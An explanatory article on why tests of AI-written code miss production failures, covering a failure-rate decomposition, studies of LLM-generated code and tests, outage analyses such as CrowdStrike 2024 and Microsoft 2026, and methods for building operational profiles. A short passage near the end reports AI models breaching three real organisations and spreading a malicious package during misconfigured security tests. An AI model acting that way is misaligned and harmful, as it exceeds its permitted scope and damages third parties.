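# Matching test data and execution environments to production for AI-generated code

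## What it means for a test to match production

Software testing means running a program on chosen cases and comparing what it does with what it should do. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a standard reference guide to software engineering, describes these cases as a finite set that testers select from a usually infinite domain of possible executions. A program can therefore pass all its tests and still fail in production, the setting where people actually use it, with its own inputs, data, machines and load. This problem is as old as testing, but it matters more now that large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text and code, write working software and often its tests.

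*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) illustrates such a failure with a small LLM-written function that refunds an order in an online shop. The function adds the order's total to the customer's credit, changes the order's status from "paid" to "refunded", and commits the changes to the database. It passes every functional test. The researchers then crashed the program after it had added the credit but before it had changed the status, and ran the job again, as an operator would after a server restart.

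The result of the second run depended on a database setting that does not appear in the function. In its default mode, Python's sqlite3 library opens a transaction, a group of writes that take effect together or not at all. The crash therefore discarded the half-finished refund, and the second run gave the customer the correct sum of 50. In autocommit mode, the database saves each write immediately, so the credit of 50 survived the crash while the order was still marked "paid", and the second run raised the credit to 100. Both behaviours are common in working systems. The web framework Django uses autocommit by default, while psycopg, a widely used driver for the PostgreSQL database, opens transactions automatically.

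Other generated code has the same problem as the refund function. Ten models wrote code for 24 backend tasks, and 1,092 of their working database solutions left no half-updated data after any crash in the default mode. When the same solutions ran in autocommit mode, crashes left half-updated data in 54% of them. All of them worked in autocommit mode when nothing crashed, so an ordinary test in either mode would have passed them. The exact percentage depends on the researchers' mix of tasks.

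### The terms

Every test has an input, an expected answer and an execution environment. In the refund example, the input is a request to refund an order of 50, and the expected answer is a credit of 50 and an order with the status "refunded". The execution environment is everything around the code that can affect its behaviour: operating system, library versions, configuration, hardware, memory, network, stored data and load. The transaction mode and the crash are both part of the refund function's environment. Testers usually choose the input and the expected answer with some care but use whatever environment is available.

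The operational profile describes how often different kinds of input and conditions occur in production. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called it a quantitative characterisation of how a system will be used. Many definitions cover only the users' tasks, but Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, split the profile for a telephone exchange at AT&T into a usage profile, for what customers do, and a configuration profile, for the set-up on which they do it.

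A reference is a source of expected answers, such as a trusted older program or a second implementation, that testers compare with the code's output. A blind spot is a combination of input and environment that occurs in production but that the tests either never exercise or exercise without being able to detect a failure. For example, if a shop runs in autocommit mode, a crash in the middle of a refund is a blind spot for any test suite that only checks uninterrupted refunds.

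Cross-sampling means drawing inputs, references and environments from separately made sources and running them in combination, so that one source can expose what another misses. The term is not established in software testing, but it covers several established practices: testing from an operational profile, comparing several implementations of one specification, combinatorial testing of configurations, and canary releases, which send a small share of live traffic to a new version before full rollout. The nearest existing term, cross-coverage testing, is narrower. *Cross-coverage testing of functionally equivalent programs* (2023) proposes running equivalent programs on the same tests and using differences in code coverage to find more test cases.

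### The failure rate in production

Let x stand for an input and e for an environment. The production failure rate F is a sum over all pairs of the two:

F = Σ P(x, e) · f(x, e)

P(x, e) is the probability that a run in production has input x in environment e, so its values add up to 1. The other factor, f(x, e), is the probability that the code fails on that pair. For many programs f is either 0 or 1, but it lies in between where timing or chance may make a complex system react differently to the same input.

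Nobody can list every pair, so in practice assessors group them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which estimates the reliability of systems built from several LLMs, divides the possible requests into classes of roughly equal difficulty and gives each a probability. Another simplification, suggested by Juhlin's split, is to estimate the frequencies of inputs and environments separately and multiply them. That works only if users behave alike on every configuration. If the customers with the oldest machines also send the largest files, the product underestimates how often that combination occurs.

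A test suite draws its pairs from another distribution, Q(x, e). In what Strigini and Littlewood's *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997) calls statistical testing, a random process produces test cases with the probabilities they would have in actual use, so Q would equal P. The guidelines list direct estimates of reliability as an advantage unique to this kind of testing. Most suites instead use what *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls directed or debug testing, in which testers choose cases to find faults and typically ignore the operational profile.

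The tests also report only those failures that the reference recognises. Write d(x, e) for the chance that it recognises a failure on a given pair. The failure rate that a suite reports, on average, is then

R = Σ Q(x, e) · f(x, e) · d(x, e)

and subtracting R from F leaves three terms:

F − R = Σ₊ (P − Q) · f + Σ₀ P · f + Σ Q · f · (1 − d)

Here Σ₊ runs over the pairs that the tests exercise, and Σ₀ over those they never exercise (Q = 0). The terms stand for wrong weights, missing pairs and unrecognised failures. Wrong weights can make the code look better or worse than it is. For example, a suite full of difficult cases may report more failures than users see. Missing pairs and unrecognised failures can only make the code look better than it is.

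Invented numbers for the refund function can illustrate the size of each term. Suppose that one in twenty discounted orders fails because of a rounding fault. Suppose also that one in ten foreign-currency orders fails, but the reference contains the same currency mistake as the code.

| Kind of refund | Production runs per 1,000 | Test runs per 1,000 | Chance of failure | Failures in production | Failures the tests report |
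|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order, no crash | 908 | 970 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted order | 80 | 20 | 5% | 4 | 1 |
| Crash and re-run in autocommit mode | 2 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Foreign currency | 10 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 7 | 1 |

The tests show one failure per thousand runs, while production has seven. Of the six failures the tests miss, they miss three because they include discounted orders too rarely, two because they never test the crash, and one because the reference is faulty.

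### Wrong weights, missing pairs and unrecognised failures

Wrong weights are the easiest of these errors to correct if P is known. One failure in 20 discounted test orders gives an estimated failure chance of 5%, and multiplying that by the 80 discounted orders in production gives the true figure of four failures. Without this correction, the distortion can be large. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a program with a common root and two branches, each ten lines long. Testers send 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other, but users split evenly between them. The rarely tested branch therefore runs 50 times as often in use as in testing, and the upper bound on the whole program's failure rate, averaged over the 30 lines, grows by a factor of (10 + 5.1 + 500) / 30, or about 17. If the tests had split evenly and the users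 unevenly, the bound would not have changed. The calculation assumes that a fault is equally likely in any line and that failures rise in proportion to how often the faulty block runs.

P is itself an estimate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is nine-tenths the easier kind would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%. The paper is about language models, not the code they write, but the same arithmetic applies to code. The paper also warns that usage records are incomplete and may contain few examples of important groups of tasks. According to *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024), conclusions from random testing about reliability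 after release hold if the operational profile is accurate.

Reweighting cannot make up for missing pairs, because the tests contain no information about f where Q is zero. In the invented example, the untested crash could add between zero and two failures per thousand, since it makes up two per thousand of production. Even that range depends on knowing how often the crash occurs, which has to be learned from production. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) describes this sort of gap in tests of real code. The researchers replaced human-written changes in open-source projects with LLM-written ones, re-ran the projects' test suites, and inspected all 212 changes by hand, tracing the code with inputs that trigger the original bugs. A high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. Some changes repaired a fault in too few places, and some changed nothing. If a suite passes a change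 that does nothing, the suite has no case that both triggers the bug and detects it.

Unrecognised failures are harder to notice than missing pairs, since the test exists, runs and passes. Adding more tests with the same reference doesn't expose the error. If the reference repeats the code's mistake, ten thousand foreign-currency refunds would pass just as ten would. References can also reject correct output, which the formula above leaves out. That wastes time, but someone will at least notice the failing test.

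### Why code coverage does not measure the match

Code coverage is the usual measure of a test suite's thoroughness. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* from ISTQB, an international certification board for testers, defines it as an analysis of which parts of the software the tests have executed and which they have not. It is calculated as a share of the code's lines or branches. The measure that matters for production is coverage of production conditions, which is the share of production runs whose input and environment the tests exercise, or Σ₊ P in the notation above. In the invented example, this share is 998 in 1,000.

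A test suite can cover every line of code and still not match production. For example, it may execute every line of the refund function without testing a crash in autocommit mode, because the crash and the mode are conditions outside the function's code.

Code coverage does not detect any of the three errors either. It does not reflect weights, because a line counts as covered whether production runs it once a year or a thousand times a second. Counting how often each line runs would not be enough, because, as Bishop points out, the failure rate can change while those counts stay the same if the values that cause failure become more common among the inputs. Coverage can also fail to reveal missing pairs. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* that tests with only ordinary inputs can reach the same line coverage as tests that also try boundary values, whenever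 both kinds of input pass through the same statements. Errors in the reference can go undetected too, because a test can add to coverage even if its assertions (the statements that compare actual with expected results) are incorrect. The same study found that 15.6% of the test failures it examined involved incorrect assertions.

Their study measured what LLM-written tests leave out, using 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. Among the tests that ran, the models tried a null value (meaning "no data") in only 34.8% of the cases where it applied, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. They tried true-or-false values in more than 93% of cases on average. These figures measure gaps relative to the source code. A missing null test is a blind spot only if production ever sends a null, which can't be determined from the code alone.

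Coverage still has some use as a warning when it is low, though high coverage gives little reason to stop testing. If production reaches a line that no test has executed, the suite is missing some production pairs.

### What AI authorship changes

The most obvious change is the volume of code. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), an argument by staff of the software company Tessl, cites a collection of 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) that AI agents wrote across 61,000 repositories, with acceptance rates between 35% and 64%. If the failure rate per change stays the same, more changes bring more failures. People also have less time to read each change, which matters because a reader who knows the running system can sometimes supply a condition that the tests lack. Checking then depends more on automatic tests, which the paper classes as fast and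 cheap but narrow. It places production incidents and customer feedback closest to the truth, though these signals arrive late and rarely point to a single change.

The same model also often writes both the code and its tests. If it misreads the task, it can produce a wrong function and a test that expects the wrong result, which lowers d where f is high. A wrong assumption about the environment can also end up in both. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports a case from a system built with an AI coding assistant in which the test files were in the same wrong place that the code expected, so the tests passed. An agent can often change the tests as well, but it can't change how the code later affects customers.

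The model may also have little information about the production system, because it works from a prompt and whatever files and tools it receives. An agent that can run commands can inspect the machine it works on, but that machine may differ from production. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness relative to a stated list of packages and versions, so the same code can be right on one machine and wrong on another. For example, code for version 4.36.2 of the transformers library may call a method that version 4.8.0 lacks or treats differently. The models tested in the paper, which are now old, did much worse on such tasks than on standard coding problems. Some mismatches appear only when the code runs. *Environment-in-the-Loop* (2026) gives the example of internal constraints that changed between versions 1 and 2 of the numerical library NumPy.

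Telling a model about the environment helps some models but not others. When Mahmud and colleagues added a sentence saying that the database connection was in autocommit mode, the share of unsafe code in that mode fell from 54% to 25% for four models accessed through online services. For six smaller coding models run locally, it fell from 78% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Prompt writers can also only include what they already know about production.

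The formula does not include who wrote the code, and much of the problem is the same whether the author is a person or a model. Mahmud and colleagues do not claim that models write worse code than people, whose programs may rely on the same library default. Shi and colleagues describe the models' tendency to favor normal inputs and expected paths as a bias that earlier research had found in human-written tests. P depends on users and machines, and it can change while the code stays the same. Bishop presents reliability data for a commercial teleswitch whose time between failures dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. He suggests this happened because the product had moved from field trials to full operation.

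## What happens when tests and production differ

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers running its software. The company had run automated tests on every version of Windows it supported. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one value that none of those tests made the software read.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024: a missing input

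CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a memory error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor and also sends out files of detection rules, which the installed sensor reads without any change to its code. The company classes these files as configuration data.

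In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a category of rules for attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism for passing data between programs. A definitions file specified 21 inputs that each rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. For each input, a rule could contain either a specific pattern or a wildcard, which accepts anything. The sensor did not need to inspect an input if the rule had a wildcard for it, so the missing 21st value caused no problem as long as every rule had a wildcard for that input.

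Every rule in CrowdStrike's tests had a wildcard in the 21st field. The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases selected to represent expected use, with rules that staff had chosen by hand. A separate stress test ran on a variety of operating systems and workloads, but its rule was meant to match any possible value. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard in the 21st field, so several deployments succeeded without exposing the fault.

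On 19 July, CrowdStrike added two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. A validation program passed them because it relied on the definitions file, which specified that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the sensor applied the rules the next time Windows notified it of communication between programs. It looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read past the end of the list, and crashed the system.

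Before that day, no rule in production used the 21st input, so the tests matched production on this point. The new file changed the production distribution P, while the test distribution Q did not change. Tests on more versions of Windows would not have helped, since a rule with a wildcard would have passed on all of them. The validation program had a different weakness. It used the definitions file as its reference, and that file did not describe what the sensor actually did.

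Running the new rule once in a real sensor would probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike had tested the category of rule when it was first created, but did not run each later rule through the sensor before release. It also did not release the rules in stages, which would have limited the number of machines affected.

CrowdStrike has since changed several of these steps. Its build tools now compare the number of inputs a category defines with the number the code supplies, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. New tests use a specific pattern in every field of every category. The company also tests each new rule and sends it to larger and larger groups of machines.

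By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so most machines had returned by then. The 99% figure doesn't measure what customers lost while their machines were down.

None of the six findings in the analysis mentions AI-written code. The sensor contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike describes the detection rules, which its engineers develop, as separate from those models.

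### Microsoft, November 2026: different hardware and load

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 began in code that had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The code ran on gateway servers, which sit between users and many Microsoft 365 services, including the email service Exchange Online. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect that made these servers unresponsive under increased load. The defect affected a configuration used by Exchange Online and was not present in standard Windows.

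Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, explained the defect in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026). The defect came from a fix for the gateway servers that Microsoft began to install in July. Under certain loads, the fix caused lock contention. A lock lets only one part of a program use a shared resource at a time, and contention occurs when many parts have to wait for the same lock. The waiting became severe enough to make the gateway servers unavailable.

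Microsoft had tested the servers under load, but with a different mix of traffic and hardware from production. The laboratory tests focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage*, Microsoft usually tests older, weaker systems to check whether an update will overload the weakest part of its network. This is sensible for many faults, because a machine with more cores can normally do more work. But lock contention can reverse that relationship, since more cores let more parts of a program compete for the same lock at once.

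Microsoft also released the update gradually, over several weeks, and observed no problems. The gateway's faulty code failed only under a particular load, and a gradual release can reveal a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur while the release is being monitored. In the CrowdStrike case, by contrast, the first machines to receive the new rules could have revealed the fault almost immediately.

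Three conditions coincided on 12 November. At 01:07 UTC, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, to the gateway that also handled Exchange Online. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, and roughly fifteen hours after the move, North American traffic reached its daily peak. Lamanna's post attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but the final report, issued four days later, attributes it to planned maintenance. Microsoft considers the combination within normal operating limits and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

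The network's own protection then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its users to other servers, which made the same defect more likely to appear there. If the servers are identical, demand stays constant and the system divides it evenly, losing 14% of capacity raises the load on each remaining server to about 1.16 times its usual level (1 / 0.86), and losing 80% raises it to five times. Because of these assumptions, the figures are only a rough guide to what happened. Internal barriers should have kept the overload within one part of the network, but a separate fault prevented this.

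More than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point, according to Lamanna. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), a summary of the final report, gives that figure only for servers in North America.

The repair was also slower because the faulty change was months old, and engineers often respond to an outage by reversing the latest update. At 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, Microsoft established that the problem was the number of unavailable servers, not a surge in traffic. Restarted servers received all the waiting requests at once and failed again. El Cronista lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, apply the patch, restart it again and return it to the pool. Staff worked through the servers in groups, and at 07:20 UTC the next day they reversed the faulty change on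 part of the capacity.

The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC on 13 November. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that access varied by region, time and connection method, and that Microsoft declared the incident resolved only on 14 November, after clearing delayed email. Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost.

International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage caused problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain, it affected hundreds of hospitals, general practices and community services, some of which cancelled operations or returned to paper records. It also disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated total losses at about $7 billion, though this figure is probably less certain than the length of the outage,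 which Microsoft could measure directly.

According to internal memos obtained by Reuters and described in Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats and struggled to keep a clear picture of the problem. Microsoft then started a programme to shed excess load, divide traffic by region and recover faster. These measures should limit the damage from a future defect, whether or not a laboratory test could have found it.

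### Did AI write the July fix?

Microsoft described the outage as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* reports that the company also ruled out an incident involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Ruling out an agent that disrupted a running system does not rule out a model that wrote part of that system months before, and neither statement identifies who or what wrote the July fix.

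El Cronista reports a broader denial, that Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools, which could refer to writing the fix, operating the network, or both. On 13 November, before Microsoft had published its reports, Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* noted that the company had not attributed the outage to AI-written code. The article also cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who claimed in April 2025 that AI was writing as much as 30% of the company's code. AI could therefore have contributed to any given change, but the figure is not evidence about this one. The available statements suggest that AI was not involved, but they do not establish who wrote the fix.

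The distinction between AI involvement and AI-written code also matters for Amazon's outages in early 2026. Press reports linked the outages to the company's use of AI, but Amazon responded that only one was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code. Both accounts can be partly true, because an AI tool can contribute to an outage without writing any code, for example by giving an engineer bad advice. Outsiders have few ways to check Amazon's account of its own systems. If that account is accurate, the outages are not examples of AI-written code that passed its tests and then failed in production.

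### A faulty safeguard and leftover data

Checks on production systems can fail, just as laboratory tests can. In October 2025, an unintended configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, Microsoft's global network for delivering web content. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that Microsoft had protections to stop such changes, but a software bug caused them to fail. Many of the network's machines then could not load properly, and the traffic they would have handled unbalanced the rest.

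The outage lasted about eight hours and affected Alaska Airlines, the bank NatWest and Heathrow airport's website, among others. In its initial explanation, Microsoft mentioned a configuration change and a software bug but not AI-written code. Like CrowdStrike's validation program, the safeguard let through a change it was meant to reject. CrowdStrike's program relied on a wrong assumption about the sensor, while Microsoft said the protection itself had malfunctioned.

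A failure can also depend on what earlier software has left on a machine. In January 2026, some Windows 11 computers could not start after installing a security update. Microsoft, quoted in PC Gamer's *Windows 11 appears to have a boot failure bug* (2026), linked the failure to the December update. The affected machines had failed to install that update and tried to roll back, which left them in what Microsoft called an improper state. Installing another update could then prevent them from starting.

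A test on a freshly installed copy of Windows would not include this condition, even with the same version and hardware as a customer's machine. The tester would need a computer on which the December update had already failed. Microsoft's explanation does not describe the tests it ran, so it is unclear whether those tests omitted such machines or included them without triggering the fault. The explanation also does not mention AI-written code.

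The owners of the affected machines bore the consequences. Microsoft had received a limited number of reports and was preparing a partial fix to keep more machines from failing to start. The fix would not repair machines that already could not start, or prevent a failed update from leaving other machines in the same improper state.

### What surveys can show

Individual outages do not show how often AI-written code fails in production. Surveys in 2026 addressed the subject more broadly. One came from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, and another from LocalStack, which sells a tool for imitating Amazon's cloud on a developer's own machine. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering leaders, covered a further survey. Customers may want New Relic's and LocalStack's products more if they worry about production failures. This is a reason to look closely at how the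 two companies chose respondents and worded questions, though it does not make their results false.

Surveys of this kind can show how many respondents report a problem. They cannot establish how much AI authorship changes the chance of failure. One reason is volume. Suppose that a company releases 500 AI-written changes a month, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a production failure, and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure that month is

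1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If the company releases 2,000 such changes, the chance rises to about 86%, even though each change is just as reliable. Survey answers about whether a company has had any failure from AI-written code would therefore be very different for the two months. The same would be true if people had written all the changes.

To estimate the effect of AI authorship, researchers would need to compare failures per change for AI-written and human-written code on similar tasks. A company may give models its simplest work, or use them mainly on new products that change quickly. Review and testing would also have to be similar, because checking AI-written changes less carefully could raise their failure rate.

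Respondents may also be wrong about the cause. Developers often edit what a model has written, so a single change can have both a human and an AI author. An outage can also have several causes. Microsoft's outage required a defect, a shift in traffic, missing capacity and the daily peak, and a respondent who had to select one cause could reasonably choose any of them. Someone who believes AI-written code is unreliable may be more likely to blame it, while a company that has invested heavily in AI tools may be less willing to.

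Such surveys still help identify what practitioners worry about and which failures deserve closer study. Repeating the same questions with the same companies every year could also show whether their answers change, but not why.

### Kinds of divergence

The opposite error occurs when a test environment can reach live systems but people believe it is isolated. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

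The table sorts these cases by what differed. CrowdStrike's outage appears twice because its tests lacked an input and its validation program used a faulty reference. None of the outages above was caused by a difference in library versions, so that row uses the transformers example from Wu, Chen and colleagues. A related problem is missing dependencies, where a package that the code needs is absent.

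| What differed | Case | Tests or checks | Production | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Wildcard in the 21st field of every rule | Specific pattern in the 21st field | Not mentioned in the six findings |
| Reference | CrowdStrike's validation program, July 2024 | Definitions file with 21 inputs | Sensor code that supplied 20 | Not mentioned in the six findings |
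| Library versions | Research example, no outage | transformers 4.36.2 | transformers 4.8.0 | Yes, in a study of code-writing models |
| Resources and load | Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Simulated traffic, mostly on machines with fewer cores | Extra Teams traffic, machines with more cores, about 14% of capacity missing | Microsoft said AI was not the cause; author of the July fix not named |
| Stored data | Windows 11, January 2026 | No description of the tests in Microsoft's explanation | Machines in an improper state after a failed update | Not mentioned in Microsoft's explanation |
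| Isolation | Anthropic's evaluations, disclosed July 2026 | Environment believed to be isolated | Live systems within the models' reach | AI models carried out the breaches |

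## Choosing test inputs and estimating what they miss

CrowdStrike's staff chose their test rules by hand to represent expected use. Testers with production records can replace some of that judgement by counting how often each kind of request occurs. They can then draw test inputs in known proportions and estimate how much of the traffic their sample still lacks.

### Building an operational profile from logs

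An operational profile begins with a list of operations. StickyMinds' *more reliable software faster and cheaper* defines an operation as a major logical task that returns control to the system when complete. Its examples, from a telephone service called Fone Follower, include entering a phone number and processing a fax call. In slides about the same service, Musa (1999) gave each operation a probability. An answered voice call for a customer without a pager had a probability of 0.18, and an unanswered one 0.17. A fax call had a probability of 0.15.

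A team with a production log can obtain such probabilities by counting. To profile its refund requests, the online shop can count single requests if the result depends only on the request and the order it names. If earlier requests also matter, the shop has to count sequences, such as a partial refund followed by a cancellation. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) describes profiles built from classes of input sequences, and adds that many programs have no profile because their inputs are not single values.

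The log also has to cover a suitable period. A mid-month week contains no month-end batch jobs, and a quiet season contains few of the refunds that follow a sale. Some requests never reach the log, for example because a gateway rejected them or the program crashed before writing the entry. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* points out that recorded feedback may be selective, so users' reports of problems do not reliably fill this gap.

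Small logs need particular care. A log of 50 requests with no legacy requests (those in an old format that some customers' software still sends) does not establish that such requests never occur. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a method called the imprecise Dirichlet model, which avoids committing to one prior belief about usage. The assessor fixes only the total weight s of the prior belief, and considers every way of spreading that weight over the classes. If m of the M requests in the log belong to a class, the estimate of that class's share then lies between

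m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

With s = 2, the log of 50 requests gives a range of 0 to 3.8% for the share of legacy requests. For a log of 5,000 requests that includes 250 legacy requests, the lower and upper limits both round to 5.0%. These limits reflect only the influence of the prior belief. Chance variation in the larger log adds about 0.6 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence.

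### Dividing inputs into classes

*More Agents, More Reliable?* suggests grouping requests into classes of similar difficulty for AI agents, using features that predict difficulty, such as task type and the availability of evidence. For the refund function, useful features might be the request format, the currency, the number of items and whether the customer has already received a partial refund.

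Classes that are too broad hide differences in failure rates. If legacy and ordinary requests share a class, the tests give one average failure rate for both, and that average becomes wrong when the mix changes. Testers can narrow the classes by adding features, but the number of classes then grows quickly. Five features with four values each make 1,024 classes, so a log of 5,000 requests would contain fewer than five per class on average.

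Testers can find some of these features by reading the code, since each branch marks a distinction the code was written to handle. But if a model generates code with no branch for orders that lack a currency, classes based on the branches will miss that case too. Testers therefore also need features of the data itself, such as empty fields, unusual lengths and old formats, which don't depend on the cases the code handles.

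*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* distinguishes partition-based testing, which divides the inputs into classes, from random testing, which draws inputs according to a probability distribution. Stratified sampling combines them by fixing the number of tests for each class and drawing inputs at random within it. Because the draw is random, the results from a class can represent all production requests in that class. If testers instead pick the strangest legacy requests they can find, the failure rate will probably be higher than it is for legacy requests in general.

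### Why testers oversample rare inputs

Suppose legacy requests make up 5% of the shop's traffic and 2% of them fail. A sample of 200 requests in production proportions would contain about 10 legacy requests. The chance that all 10 succeed and the sample misses the fault is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. With 100 legacy requests, the chance of missing it falls to 13%.

The shop therefore tests 100 legacy and 100 ordinary requests, and finds 2 failures among the legacy requests and none among the ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 2 in 200, or 1%. This overstates the rate in production, because half the tests used a format that only one request in twenty has. The weighted estimate multiplies each class's failure rate by its share of traffic:

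0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.1%

The weights need to be accurate. If legacy requests actually make up 10% of traffic, the estimate doubles to 0.2%.

The 0.1% estimate is also less certain than it looks, because 100 ordinary requests without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Since ordinary requests are 95% of traffic, they alone could add about 2.8 percentage points to the overall rate. Oversampling told the shop more about legacy requests, but the largest remaining uncertainty is about ordinary requests, which made up a smaller share of the tests than of traffic.

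Neyman allocation, a standard formula from survey sampling, balances these needs. For a fixed number of tests, the overall estimate varies least if each class's sample is proportional to p√(f(1 − f)), where p is the class's share of traffic and f is its failure rate. Testers have to guess f in advance. If they guess 2% for legacy requests and 0.1% for ordinary ones, 38 of the 200 tests go to legacy requests. That is 19% of the sample, which is nearly four times their share of traffic but much less than half.

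The shop may still have good reason to test more legacy requests than this, because the formula treats all failures as equally costly. If a failed legacy refund costs the shop 1,000 euros and a failed ordinary refund costs 10, one legacy failure does as much damage as 100 ordinary ones. To estimate the expected loss, the shop can multiply each class's contribution to the failure rate by the cost of one failure in that class, then add the results. It can also choose its sample to make that estimate more precise. It should report the expected loss separately from the failure rate, because readers could easily confuse the two.

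Finding failures quickly and estimating how often they occur are different aims, and the best inputs for one may not suit the other. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of selecting inputs for 17 models that classify code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Measures of a model's uncertainty were effective for finding its errors early, while features from its internal representation of the input gave more robust estimates of accuracy. Statistical sampling methods did not systematically sacrifice one aim for the other, though results varied considerably between tasks and models.

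The study excluded models that generate code, because a generated program is a sequence rather than a single label. Its results therefore do not directly apply to choosing inputs for an AI-written function, but the statistical principle still does. Testers can give suspicious inputs a higher chance of selection if they record each input's chance and weight its result by the inverse of that chance.

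### Private data and software without a history

Production requests often contain names, addresses and payment details, which a company may not be free to copy into a test system. Masking replaces these details with invented ones, but it can also remove the features that cause failures. If masking turns every surname into "Customer" and a number, the tests will include no surnames that are very long or contain apostrophes or accents. Similarly, moving every date by 30 days removes the link between a refund and the end of a month. Masking also has to give each customer the same replacement everywhere, or that customer's records will no longer match.

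Another approach is to count the requests in each class inside the protected system and export only the profile. Testers then write or generate new requests in each class. The counts can still disclose information about individuals, because a class with a single member may describe a recognisable person. Removing small classes to protect privacy also removes some of the rare inputs that testers most need.

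Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real data, reproduces only the patterns the generator captured. For example, a generator that draws the currency and the request format separately may almost never produce a combination that is common in production. If a language model writes the synthetic requests, it may leave out the same cases as the model that wrote the code. The company can check for some of these gaps by running an existing version of the program on real and synthetic requests inside the protected system and comparing the error rates. A large difference would suggest the synthetic data lacks something important.

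New software has no production log from which to measure a profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* allows a team to declare one instead, and records from an older product or a similar service can help. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, a public dataset is only a proxy unless someone has established how it relates to the intended use. It is therefore better to calculate results for a range of plausible profiles than for one. If legacy requests could make up anything from 2% to 15% of traffic, the shop's weighted failure rate would lie between 0.04% and 0.3%. If every failure rate in that range is acceptable, uncertainty about the profile does not affect the decision to release. Otherwise, the shop needs a more precise estimate of the share of legacy requests, perhaps from a trial with a few customers.

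### Comparing test inputs with production inputs

Once testers have a set of inputs, they can check whether it resembles production without first choosing classes. One method is to train a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels, to distinguish test inputs from production inputs. Testers mix equal numbers of each, label every input with its origin, train the classifier on part of the mixture, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy will be close to 50%. If it is measured on 1,000 inputs, its accuracy would then usually fall between 47% and 53%. An accuracy of 65% would be strong evidence that the two sets differ.

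The inputs that the classifier identifies most confidently also help testers find how the test and production data differ. They may be production requests that leave a field empty when no test request does, or test requests with an obvious artefact, such as customer numbers that all begin with 999. Testers should remove such artefacts before training the classifier, because it will otherwise rely on them and may ignore differences that affect the software.

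A classifier's output can also supply weights for test results. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of coming from production, inputs like it are about four times as common in production as in the tests, so its test result should get a weight of four. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

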